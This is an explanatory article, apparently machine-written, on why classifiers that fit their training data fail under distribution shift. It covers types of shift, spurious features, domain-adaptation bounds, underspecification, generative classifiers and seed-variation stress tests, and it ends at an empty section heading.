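# Why classifiers that fit their training data can fail on new distributions, and how far combining them helps

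## Classifiers, test sets and changes of distribution

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of several classes, usually by giving each class a probability. For example, it may sort photographs by animal species, or emails into "spam" and "not spam". Many modern classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers (parameters, or weights) whose values come from training on examples that people have labelled. The usual measure of success is accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier puts in the right class. A classifier can have high accuracy on new examples from the source of its training data and much lower accuracy on examples from elsewhere, such as a different hospital, camera or year. One common response is to combine several classifiers into an ensemble.

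### Training and the held-out test set

The loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. A common loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class. If a photograph shows a cow and the model gives "cow" a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. If the model gives it a probability of 0.1, the loss is about 2.30. The training procedure takes a small batch of examples, computes the loss, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with the next batch. Over many rounds, this reduces the average loss on the training data, which statisticians call the empirical risk.

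Ideally, training would minimise the risk, which is the expected loss over the whole population that the examples came from. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, explains that nobody has data for the whole population, so training minimises the average loss over the training data instead. This average depends only on the probabilities the model outputs, not on which properties of the input produced them. Training can therefore produce many models that are equally accurate on familiar data but behave differently elsewhere. This is called underspecification.

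A low training loss is weak evidence that a classifier will work on new data. A program that stores every training photograph with its label and looks the labels up has perfect training accuracy, but can only guess the labels of new photographs. Developers therefore keep some labelled examples out of training and measure accuracy on those. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) calls this split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

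Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification* calculates how accurately a held-out test set measures a classifier's error. When a fixed classifier labels n fresh examples from a population, the share it gets wrong is an unbiased estimate of its error rate on that population, with a standard deviation of at most √(0.25/n). With 2,500 examples, that limit is one percentage point. With 10,000, the builder can be about 95% confident that the measured error is within one point of the true error. This figure relies on a large-sample approximation. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds at any sample size, raises the number of examples needed to roughly 15,000.

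The guarantee has two conditions. The first is that the builder chose the classifier without using the test set in any way. A team that tries twenty models on one test set and keeps the one with the best score has partly selected for luck. Designing the next model after seeing the last one's score also leaks information from the test set into the model.

The other condition is that the test examples come from the same population as the inputs the classifier will receive in use. A test on 10,000 photographs from one source estimates the classifier's accuracy on further photographs from that source, but not on photographs from any other. Collecting a million more from the same source would make the estimate more precise but would not extend it to other sources. Researchers therefore distinguish two scores. In-distribution (ID) accuracy is accuracy on new examples from the same source as the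 training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on examples from a different source.

### Overfitting and failure under shift

The drop from training accuracy to OOD accuracy is the sum of two gaps:

training accuracy − OOD accuracy = (training accuracy − ID accuracy) + (ID accuracy − OOD accuracy)

The gap between training and ID accuracy measures overfitting. The memorising program is the extreme case, since it has fitted its training examples but learned nothing general about the population. An ordinary held-out test set reveals this gap, and more training data from the same source usually shrinks it.

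The gap between ID and OOD accuracy is a different failure, and an ordinary held-out test set cannot show it. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, measured it with camera traps, which are fixed cameras that photograph wildlife when triggered by motion or heat. They trained a network to recognise 15 classes of animal in images from ten sites in the American Southwest, then tested it on images taken on other days at those sites and at nine new sites in the same region. The error rate was 19.06% at the familiar sites and 41.04% at the new ones.

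Both test sets consisted of new images, so memorising individual photographs cannot account for the difference between them. The mix of species was also similar at the two groups of sites, and Beery and colleagues conclude that it probably does not account for the loss. What had changed was mainly the background and the lighting. (They do speak at one point of "overfitting" to the training backgrounds. The usage is common and understandable, but it gives one name to two gaps that need different tests and different remedies.)

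### Three types of distribution shift

Write x for the input and y for its label. Then p(x) describes how often each kind of input turns up, p(y) how common each class is, and p(y|x) how probable each label is once the input is known. A data source is a joint distribution p(x, y) over inputs and labels together, and distribution shift means any difference between the joint distribution in training and the one in use. The joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

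p(x, y) = p(y|x) p(x) = p(x|y) p(y)

Researchers name types of distribution shift according to which factor changes and which stays the same. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) does this for models that track what students know.

In covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. Brightness and contrast change, but the correct label for a pedestrian does not.

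In label shift, p(y) changes but p(x|y) does not. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia classifier built in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease, and still in use during a winter outbreak. Pneumonia is more common during the outbreak but looks the same on an X-ray.

Label shift nearly always changes p(y|x) as well. Suppose that 80% of patients with pneumonia cough and 10% of other patients do. If 0.1% of patients have pneumonia in August, a coughing patient has it with probability 0.8%. If 5% have it in January, that probability rises to about 30%. A classifier with the August rate built in will diagnose pneumonia far too rarely in January, although the symptoms have not changed.

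Correlation shift is a change in p(y|x), the relation of label to input. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of soft drinks, which have different names in different regions of the United States. In a more extreme example from the same chapter, the labels "cat" and "dog" swap overnight. The photographs themselves don't change, so nobody could detect the swap from unlabelled photographs, let alone correct for it. Any guarantee about a method's performance on a new distribution therefore requires some assumption about how that distribution relates to the old one.

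*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) justifies writing p(y|x) as a probability on the ground that real labels contain noise and depend on causes that the input does not record. A fixed labelling rule, under which a given photograph of a cow is always labelled "cow", is the special case in which one label has all the probability for each input. In that case the types of shift may not be distinct, because a single change can satisfy the definitions of both covariate shift and label shift.

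Papers do not use these names consistently. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, collected published definitions of covariate shift and found that some require p(y|x) to stay the same and one requires it to change. They use "dataset shift" for any change in the joint distribution and "prior probability shift" for label shift, which other papers call "target shift". Many papers call correlation shift "concept shift" or "concept drift", sometimes adding the requirement that p(x) stay fixed.

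Definitions of label shift still vary. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) defines it as a change in p(y) with p(y|x) fixed, whereas the usual definition holds p(x|y) fixed. Under the paper's definition, label shift is a kind of covariate shift, because p(y) can change with p(y|x) fixed only if p(x) also changes. It is safer to check which distribution a paper holds fixed than to rely on the name.

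### Spurious and invariant features

A feature is any property of the input that a classifier can use, such as a colour, a texture or an outline. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) explains the two kinds that matter here with a thought experiment. Someone trains a network on photographs of cows and camels, with most of the cows in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. The network fails on easy pictures of cows on a sandy beach because it reached a low training loss by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels.

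The background in this example is a spurious feature, which predicts the label in training but not reliably elsewhere. The animal's shape is an invariant feature, which predicts the label equally well in every distribution under consideration. Formally, a feature z is invariant across a set of data sources if p(y|z) is the same in all of them.

Arjovsky and colleagues suppose that 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass, and 90% in another's. If we also assume that cows and camels are equally common and that 10% of the camels stand on grass in every country, a grassy background means "cow" with probability 0.89 in the first country and 0.90 in the second. In the pooled photographs, it looks like an excellent cue. In a third country, where only 10% of the cows stand on grass, the probability is 0.5 and the cue is worthless. Training methods that try to find the invariant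 features have to work from differences like the one between 0.89 and 0.90. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) points out that the success of one such method depends on the spurious relations varying between the training sources while the relevant ones stay the same.

Beery and colleagues did not train a network to tell cows from camels, although *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) credits them with doing so and the example has entered the literature as if it were a real experiment. They printed three photographs of cows with the tags that a commercial image-recognition service gave each one. The service tagged the cow in a pasture as "cow" with 0.99 confidence, but "cow" was not among its top five tags for either of the two beach photographs. The evidence in their paper is the camera-trap measurement.

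Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task as well as the data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the example of classifying birds as landbirds or waterbirds. Waterbirds do spend more time near water, so the link between background and label exists outside the dataset, and the background would be the relevant feature for classifying habitats. Other spurious links come only from how people collected the data, as when one photographer's signature appears on all the waterbird pictures and no others. Researchers also call reliance on spurious features shortcut learning or Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading its questioners' faces.

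When features are spurious, the type of shift can depend on what x stands for. Suppose a larger share of beach photographs now contain cows. If x is the whole photograph, a cow on a beach is still labelled "cow", so p(y|x) has not changed and this is covariate shift. If x is only the background, the probability of "cow" given sand has increased, so this is correlation shift. With images, correlation shift usually has this second sense, because the correct label for a whole image rarely changes.

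*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) defines two kinds of shift in terms of features. "Diversity shift" comes from features that occur in only one of the two datasets, and "correlation shift" comes from features that occur in both but have a different relation to the label in each. Diversity shift is therefore similar to covariate shift but not identical to it. The paper's standard example of correlation shift is a set of handwritten digits coloured red or green, where colour is correlated with the label in training and the correlation is reversed in the test data.

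### Ensembles

An ensemble combines the outputs of several models, called its members, into one prediction, in the hope that their errors differ and partly cancel. A deep ensemble consists of neural networks trained separately, usually with only the random seed changed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the training examples. Diversity is how much the members' predictions differ on the same input.

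The simplest way to combine members is a vote: each member names its most probable class, and the class with the most votes wins. Prediction averaging instead takes the mean of the members' probabilities and picks the class with the highest mean. The two rules can disagree. Suppose three models look at the same photograph:

| | Probability of "cow" | Probability of "camel" | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
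| Model A | 0.60 | 0.40 | cow |
| Model B | 0.55 | 0.45 | cow |
| Model C | 0.05 | 0.95 | camel |
| Mean | 0.40 | 0.60 | |

Voting gives "cow", two to one, but averaging the predictions gives "camel" because Model C is nearly certain and the other two are close to undecided. Whether Model C's certainty deserves that much weight depends on its calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives a class a probability of 0.95, it is right about 95% of the time.

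Weight averaging combines the members into a single network by averaging each parameter across them. If f(x; θ) is the output of a network with parameters θ, prediction averaging with two members computes ½[f(x; θ₁) + f(x; θ₂)], while weight averaging computes f(x; ½(θ₁ + θ₂)). Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, call these the output space ensemble and the weight space ensemble. With ten members, prediction averaging takes ten runs per input and weight averaging takes one, but weight averaging needs members with the same architecture, so that each parameter in one has a counterpart in the others.

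Averaging the weights of an ensemble's members can give a different result from averaging their outputs, even when the members agree perfectly. For example, a toy network might multiply its input by one weight and then multiply the result by a second. If one member has weights 1 and 3 and the other has 3 and 1, both triple the input, and so does the average of their outputs. Averaging their weights gives 2 and 2, and a network with those weights multiplies the input by four.

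## Theory of why a good fit can fail on new data

Learning theorists have worked out which assumptions about the relation between two data sources guarantee that a classifier trained on the first will have low error on the second.

### A bound on the error on a new source

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on how often a classifier errs on data from a new source. Their theorem covers tasks with two classes. Let S be the training source, T the new source (the "target"), and H the set of classifiers that training could return, such as one network with every possible setting of its parameters. Write e(h, S) and e(h, T) for the error rates of a classifier h on the two sources. Then for every h in H,

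e(h, T) ≤ e(h, S) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

A held-out test set estimates the source error, e(h, S).

The divergence, d(S, T), measures how much the inputs differ between S and T in ways that affect classifiers in H. Two classifiers in H may disagree at different rates on inputs from S and inputs from T. The largest gap between these two rates, over all pairs of classifiers in H, is ½ d(S, T). This gap lies between 0 and 1, and estimating it requires inputs from both sources but no labels. In practice, one trains another classifier to tell inputs of S from inputs of T. The better it does, the larger the divergence.

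The joint error, λ, is the smallest sum of error rates on S and T that any classifier in H achieves. It depends on the labels, and it is small if a single classifier does well on both sources, whether or not training finds that classifier.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier with the smallest sum. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where h and h* disagree. Their rate of disagreement on the target exceeds their rate on the training source by at most ½ d(S, T). On the training source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these limits gives the bound.

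Suppose a classifier has a source error of 0.05. If half the divergence is 0.10 and the joint error is 0.03, the target error is at most 0.18. If they are 0.60 and 0.40, the bound is 1.05, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The classifier may still do well on the target in that case, but its low source error does not guarantee it.

The divergence and the joint error can both easily be large. A flexible network can probably tell one camera-trap site from another by the background, which would put half the divergence near 1 even though the background has no bearing on the species. The joint error is a bigger problem because nobody can estimate it without labelled target data. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) lists it as the "nonestimable term" that recurs in bounds of this kind. Both terms are also the same for every classifier in H, so two classifiers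 with equal source error have the same bound, even if one fails on the target and the other does not.

Some methods try to shrink the divergence by transforming the inputs until source and target look alike. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, showed that this can increase the joint error. In their example, the source inputs are numbers spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −½ and label 0 below. The target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1½ and label 0 above. A classifier that answers 1 between −½ and 1½ is always right on both. Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input makes both sets fill the interval from 0 to 1, so the divergence is zero. But label 1 now lies above ½ in the source and below ½ in the target, so any answer that is right for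 one is wrong for the other. The joint error rises from 0 to 1, and a classifier with perfect source accuracy gets every target input wrong.

### When covariate shift is harmless

Covariate shift leaves p(y|x) unchanged, so a model that has learned the true p(y|x) has nothing to relearn. A model class is well specified if some setting of its parameters gives the true p(y|x). *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) shows that for such a class, under some technical conditions, maximum likelihood estimation on source data achieves the best possible worst-case loss on the target, up to a constant factor. For a classifier, maximum likelihood estimation means minimising the cross-entropy loss on the training data.

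The shift can still increase the number of training examples needed. Ge and colleagues show that the excess loss on the target is roughly proportional to tr(B A⁻¹)/n, where n is the number of training examples and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A and B are the Fisher information matrices of the training source and the target, which measure how strongly the data from each depend on the parameters. With no shift, the trace equals the number of parameters. In the one-parameter model y = βx plus noise, if the target inputs are ten times as large as the training inputs, the trace is 100 rather than 1, and reaching the same target loss takes about 100 times as many examples.

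The model that fits the training distribution best may not fit a new one best if the model class does not contain the true relation. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) gives the example of a linear model and a quadratic relation. Suppose that y = x² and that the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best straight line over that range is y = x − 1/6, which is a fair approximation. But at x = 2.5 the line gives 2.33, while the true value is 6.25.

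Importance weighting can repair this kind of failure. It multiplies the loss on each training example by how common that input is in the target data divided by how common it is in the training data, which makes the average an unbiased estimate of the target loss. If a few training inputs lay between 2 and 3, weighting them heavily would produce a line that fits that range, but if none did, there would be no examples there to weight. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) notes that the weighted estimates have large variance, and that source data typically fail to cover the target in high-dimensional problems. Photographs are high-dimensional, with a separate number for every pixel.

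*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example of what can happen without coverage. A version with round numbers has 200 equally spaced points along a line. The odd-numbered points are the target, all in class 1, and the even-numbered points are the training source, all in class 0. Each point has one fixed label, so this is covariate shift. Every classifier in H assigns class 1 to the left of some threshold and class 0 to the right. The two sets interleave, so half the divergence is only 0.01. Yet a classifier with no source error must assign class 0 from the second point onwards, which makes it wrong on at least 99% of the target. The joint error of 0.99 accounts for the failure.

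Ben-David, Luu and colleagues also proved that, without labelled target data, no algorithm can guarantee success if the only assumptions are covariate shift and a small divergence. The same is true if the only assumptions are covariate shift and a small joint error.

Ge and colleagues argue that large modern models are approximately well specified because they can represent almost any relation. This is a reasonable answer to the straight-line problem. But their main theorem also assumes that the training loss has a single lowest point, whereas a large neural network can usually reach a very low loss with many different parameter settings. Those settings can give the same predictions on data from the training source but different predictions on other data.

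### Structural failure

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two causes of failure on new data, underspecification and structural failure. In a structural failure, the rule that best fits the training source is wrong for the new source.

Coloured MNIST is a clean case of structural failure. Arjovsky and colleagues built it from MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits. They gave each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9. They then flipped that label with probability 25% to get the final label, so the digit's shape agrees with the final label 75% of the time. They coloured images with final label 1 red and those with final label 0 green, but swapped the colours at random in 20% of cases in one training setting, 10% in a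 second and 90% in the test setting. Colour therefore agrees with the final label 80% and 90% of the time in the two training settings, or 85% when they are pooled equally, and 10% of the time in the test setting.

The two kinds of noise are independent, so the share of images in each category follows by multiplication:

| Label that shape indicates | Label that colour indicates | Share of pooled training images | Share of test images |
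|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 63.75% | 7.5% |
| right | wrong | 11.25% | 67.5% |
| wrong | right | 21.25% | 2.5% |
| wrong | wrong | 3.75% | 22.5% |

The choice between following shape and following colour matters only where they disagree. In the pooled training data, colour alone is right in 21.25% of all images and shape alone in 11.25%, so the most accurate rule always follows colour and ignores shape. The colour rule scores 63.75 + 21.25 = 85% on the training settings and 7.5 + 2.5 = 10% in the test. The shape rule scores 75% in all three settings.

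Arjovsky and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way, and it scored 87.4% in the training settings and 17.1% in the test. It almost always followed colour, and it presumably memorised some training images, since no rule can beat 85% on new images from those settings. A network that saw the images only in greyscale scored 73.5% and 73.0%. The paper's proposed method, invariant risk minimisation, penalises a network unless the same final classifier is optimal in every training setting. It scored 70.8% and 66.9%, giving up some training accuracy for a large gain in the test.

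The example also shows how little the bound of Ben-David and colleagues can help in choosing a rule. If H contains only classifiers that use shape and colour, half the divergence is about 0.375, because shape and colour disagree on 32.5% of the training images and 70% of the test images. The joint error is 0.50, because the shape rule gets 25% of the images wrong in both training and test. The bound is then 1.025 for the colour rule and 1.125 for the shape rule. Both figures are useless as limits because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The colour rule also has the lower bound, although it gets 90% of the test images wrong and the shape rule gets 25% wrong.

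More data from the same training settings would not help, because the colour rule would still fit best even with unlimited data. Retraining with a new random seed would not help either, so the error is one of bias rather than variance.

The construction needs the 25% label noise, because without it shape would always predict the label and the best fit would follow shape. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* says more generally that models tend to learn a shortcut when the relevant features are noisier than the spurious ones. This can also happen unintentionally. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photographs do not show, in which case the most accurate classifier for those photographs would have to use the ink. But the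 ink would be absent when a classifier was used to help with the diagnosis.

### Underspecification

D'Amour and colleagues call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many predictors with nearly the same held-out performance on the training source, even when the model design and training data stay fixed. Coloured MNIST becomes an example if we remove the label noise and make colour always agree with the label in training. A classifier can then score 100% using either shape or colour alone, so testing on held-out images from the training source can't show whether a network reads digits or colours.

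Chance differences in a model's starting weights can change how it classifies new data, even when they don't affect its fit to the training data. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the two features are always equal in training, and the correct output is their common value. Any weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly. Because the features are equal, gradient training changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so the difference between the weights stays at its starting value. A run that starts at (0.9, −0.3) ends at (1.1, −0.1), and one that starts at (−0.3, 0.9) ends at (−0.1, 1.1). Both models are correct on every training input, but on a new input where x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the first gives 1.2 and the second gives −1.2. If the sign decides the class, they assign this input to opposite classes.

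D'Amour and colleagues tell the two causes apart by comparing models trained in the same way. If the data favour a wrong rule, the models should share the same defect. If the data fit several rules, the models should do about equally well on the training source but differ on the new one. The paper reports this second pattern for networks that differ only in random seed. These differences are variance, so averaging several models can reduce them.

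Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, propose a measure of underspecification. It uses the largest subset of a model class whose members have low training error, low validation error and different predictions on OOD data. The degree of underspecification is the volume of this subset in parameter space, divided by the volume of the whole class. The formal definition requires any two members to disagree on nearly every OOD input. This is too strict for the two-class tasks it covers, because at least two of any three models must agree on any given input. Requiring only frequent disagreement makes the definition more useful. Teney and colleagues conclude that, without further assumptions, validation data from the training source cannot identify the model that will do best elsewhere. This conclusion does not depend on how strictly disagreement is defined.

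However, models trained on underspecified data do not always differ. Even if the data do not determine whether a model should use shape or colour, every training run may still produce a model that relies on colour, because something in the training procedure favours it. The models would then fail together on new data, much as in a structural failure, and averaging them would help little.

### Why gradient training settles on easy features

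One reason to expect such a shared preference is that a feature learned early removes most of the training signal for learning others. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) describes this mechanism, drawing on earlier work. With cross-entropy loss and two classes, the gradient of an example's loss with respect to the model's score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct class. For an untrained model with p = 0.5, that size is 0.5. If the model then learns to recognise grass and gives cows on grass a probability of 0.99, the gradient from each of those photographs shrinks to 0.01, so the signal for learning the shape of a cow from them is fifty times weaker.

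Suppose that 95 of 100 cow photographs show grass and five show sand, and that the model gives "cow" a probability of 0.99 on grass and 0.01 on sand. Under cross-entropy loss, the gradient at the model's output for each photograph has size one minus that probability, so the 95 contribute 0.95 in total and the five contribute 4.95. Most of the remaining gradient therefore comes from the five photographs on sand, but a large network can memorise those without learning what cows look like.

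Ease of learning is probably not the whole explanation, since *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* reports that models sometimes learn a shortcut that is no easier to learn than the relevant feature. Li and colleagues also cite theoretical work that traces the problem to the tendency of cross-entropy training to find rules that separate the classes by a wide margin, which can favour a spurious feature even when it is less reliable than the relevant one.

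### Generative classifiers as a test of the idea

If vanishing gradients cause classifiers to rely on shortcuts, training with an objective whose gradient does not vanish should reduce that reliance. Li and colleagues tested this with generative classifiers. An ordinary, or discriminative, classifier learns p(y|x), while a generative classifier learns p(x|y), the probability of the whole input given the label. It then uses Bayes' rule to choose the class with the highest p(x|y)p(y). To model p(x|y), it has to account for every part of the photograph, not just the grass.

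The image classifiers use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from a picture. The classifier adds noise to an image, removes it once for each class on the assumption that the image belongs to that class, and picks the class that gives the smallest error. The text classifier uses a language model to calculate how probable the passage is for each class, with a marker for that class at the start, and picks the class that makes the passage most probable.

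They trained all models from scratch on five benchmarks and used only ID data to select among them. Accuracy under shift is OOD accuracy for Camelyon, and for the other four it is worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on whichever group of examples the model handles worst. All figures are percentages:

| Benchmark | ID, standard training | ID, generative | Shift, standard training | Shift, best discriminative method | Shift, generative |
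|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (type of bird) | 88.8 | 96.8 | 32.2 | 32.9 | 79.4 |
| CelebA (blond hair or not) | 92.4 | 91.2 | 50.5 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon (tissue slides, new hospital) | 95.2 | 98.3 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1 | 62.8 | 27.5 | 31.8 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 90.6 | 79.8 | 53.3 | 58.1 | 61.4 |

The generative classifiers did best under shift on all five benchmarks, but their advantage varies widely. It is more than 46 points on Waterbirds and half a point on CelebA, where the best discriminative method rebalances the classes in the training data. On CivilComments, it comes with a loss of nearly 11 points in ID accuracy. On Waterbirds and FMoW, the OOD gain is about what the higher ID accuracy would predict. On CelebA, CivilComments and possibly Camelyon, the generative classifiers show effective robustness, meaning their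 OOD accuracy is higher than their ID accuracy would predict.

To check the mechanism, Li and colleagues measured the size of the gradients during training on CivilComments. In the discriminative model, the gradient from majority examples, where the spurious feature works, soon fell almost to zero. The gradient from minority examples started high and later decayed too. In the generative model, the two groups had similar gradients throughout, and these rose slightly. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because a generative model's gradient stays large as long as there is some way to make an individual input more probable, which there always is. Part of that gradient may have nothing to do with classification.

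They also tested two other explanations. Larger discriminative networks did no better on Waterbirds, so the greater size of the diffusion models is unlikely to explain the result. On CivilComments, they kept the architecture fixed and trained a discriminative model to predict the text as well as the label. Its worst-group accuracy was 35.4%, against 35.7% without the extra task and 61.4% for the generative classifier. Learning to predict the text therefore helped only when the model predicted it given the label.

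Li and colleagues simulated data with one relevant feature, one spurious feature that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and about a thousand noise features. When the relevant feature was very consistent, a simple generative method put almost no weight on the spurious feature after as few as 16 examples, while logistic regression, its discriminative counterpart, needed thousands to do the same. But when they made the relevant feature four times as variable, the generative method did worse than logistic regression both in-distribution and out-of-distribution.

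The amount of computation is another limit. Classifying one image on the two-class benchmarks took 100 noise samples for each class, or 200 runs of the network. According to the paper, this is too much computation to be practical. The main comparison also leaves out pretrained networks. In a preliminary check on CelebA, pretraining improved the discriminative model but closed little of the gap in effective robustness.

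A generative classifier does not avoid a structural failure either. If it learned p(x|y) perfectly from the pooled Coloured MNIST training data, Bayes' rule would give the same p(y|x) that an ideal discriminative classifier learns. The generative classifier would then predict from colour, scoring 85% on the training settings and 10% in the test.

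## Stress tests of models with equal test scores

D'Amour and colleagues tested for underspecification by retraining image, medical and language models, several of them designed for real use, with new random seeds.

### The retraining protocol

The experimenters train a set of models with the same data, architecture and training code, changing only the random seed. They then test every model on held-out data from the same source as the training data. If the scores nearly match, this ordinary testing gives no reason to prefer one model to another. They then run all the models on a stress test, which uses inputs chosen to reveal how a model behaves outside ordinary testing. A wide spread of scores on the stress test means that this behaviour depends on the random seed.

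Some stress tests use shifted data, such as blurred photographs or images from a new camera. Others compare accuracy across subgroups of the ordinary test set. A third kind changes one detail that should not matter, such as replacing "a man" with "a woman", and checks whether the output changes.

Stress-test scores can also vary for less interesting reasons. Small differences in ID accuracy might predict the stress-test scores, so D'Amour and colleagues calculate the correlation between the two. The variation might also be due to chance, especially on a small test set, so they estimate how much the scores would vary if errors were assigned to the models at random.

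### Fifty networks trained on ImageNet

In their largest image experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. They also took one copy of Big Transfer (BiT), a larger network pretrained on a much bigger image collection, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on ImageNet in 30 separate runs. These runs differed in their seeds and in how they set the starting values of the newly added parameters.

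The stress tests were ImageNet-C, which applies artificial corruptions to the ImageNet test images, and ObjectNet, which has new photographs of familiar kinds of object in varied settings. The corruptions below are at their highest intensity. Figures are percentages, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets:

| Test images | ResNet-50, 50 runs | BiT, 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ID) | 75.9 (0.11) | 86.2 (0.09) |
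| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Contrast changed | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Brightness changed | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

For ResNet-50, the spread on pixelated images was about 22 times the spread on ordinary ones. On images with changed brightness, it was only about three times the ordinary spread, so the effect depends heavily on the kind of shift. Pretraining on more data did not remove the effect. The BiT models varied less than the ResNet-50 models on pixelated images but more on images with changed contrast.

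In-distribution accuracy poorly predicted which run would do best on the stress tests. On ImageNet-C, none of its correlations with stress-test accuracy was distinguishable from zero. On ObjectNet, the rank correlation was 0.22 for ResNet-50, which could also be due to chance, and 0.47 for BiT, which probably was not.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, changing only the seed. Their accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.15 points. He then split the test set in half and picked the quarter of the networks that did best on the first half. On the second half, they beat the average by only 0.02 points, so almost all of the spread was luck with particular test images. A calculation that treats each network's errors on different images as independent predicts nearly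 the same standard deviation, 0.145 points. Jordan found that this no longer holds when the training and test distributions differ, because the networks then differ in real quality.

If errors are independent, the standard deviation of accuracy on the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set cannot exceed 0.22 points. The ID spread of 0.11 points is below that limit. The spread on pixelated versions of the same images is 2.4 points, more than ten times the limit, so random errors cannot explain it. The ObjectNet spread is smaller, but D'Amour and colleagues calculate that random errors would produce one at least as large with a probability of 0.002 for ResNet-50 and lower for BiT.

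The models also disagreed far more often on shifted data. On average, two ResNet-50 networks gave different answers on 16% of ImageNet images and 51% of ObjectNet images. Part of the increase comes from the classes that ObjectNet covers, since the networks disagreed on 24.5% of the ImageNet images in those classes. For BiT, disagreement rose from 6.4% to 25.3%.

Disagreement on individual images matters more for ensembles than the spread of overall scores. The ResNet-50 networks' accuracy on ObjectNet had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points, but any two of them disagreed on half the images. Models with equal accuracy can make errors on different images, and averaging their predictions can then correct some of those errors.

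### Variation between runs and errors common to every run

The ResNet-50 networks differ only in their seed, so the experiment isolates arbitrary variation between runs. It cannot detect errors that every run makes, such as those caused by relying on the same texture, so a small spread between runs is not evidence that a pipeline has learned a good rule. D'Amour and colleagues add that changing only the seed underestimates underspecification, since varying other arbitrary choices, such as the optimisation algorithm or the batch size, would probably reveal more variation.

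The seed also does not explain why mean accuracy fell so steeply. On pixelated images it dropped by 56 points, more than 20 times the standard deviation between runs. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 50 networks should score about 25%, which is about 51 points below its ImageNet accuracy. Some loss may be unavoidable because heavy pixelation destroys information, but BiT classified 55.5% of the same images correctly, so much of the information must have remained. The experiment is strong evidence that underspecification exists in ordinary pipelines, but it does not show that underspecification causes most of the loss.

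The disagreement figures give a rough lower limit on the errors that runs share. Two ResNet-50 networks agree on 49% of ObjectNet images, and they can both be right on at most 26%. So they give the same wrong answer on at least 23% of the images, which is nearly a third of each network's errors. For BiT, the same calculation gives 23% of the images and nearly half of the errors. When two models rank the same wrong class first, that class also has the highest average probability.

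D'Amour and colleagues also averaged the predictions of the ResNet-50 networks. Averaging more of them raised accuracy on ImageNet and on the stress tests, but on pixelated images the average of all 50 never beat the best single network. They conclude that selecting a model with the right behaviour may work better than averaging. However, finding the best network requires testing all 50 on labelled pixelated images. Without labelled data from the new source, one would have to pick a network blindly, so the average is the better choice.

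### Medical and language models

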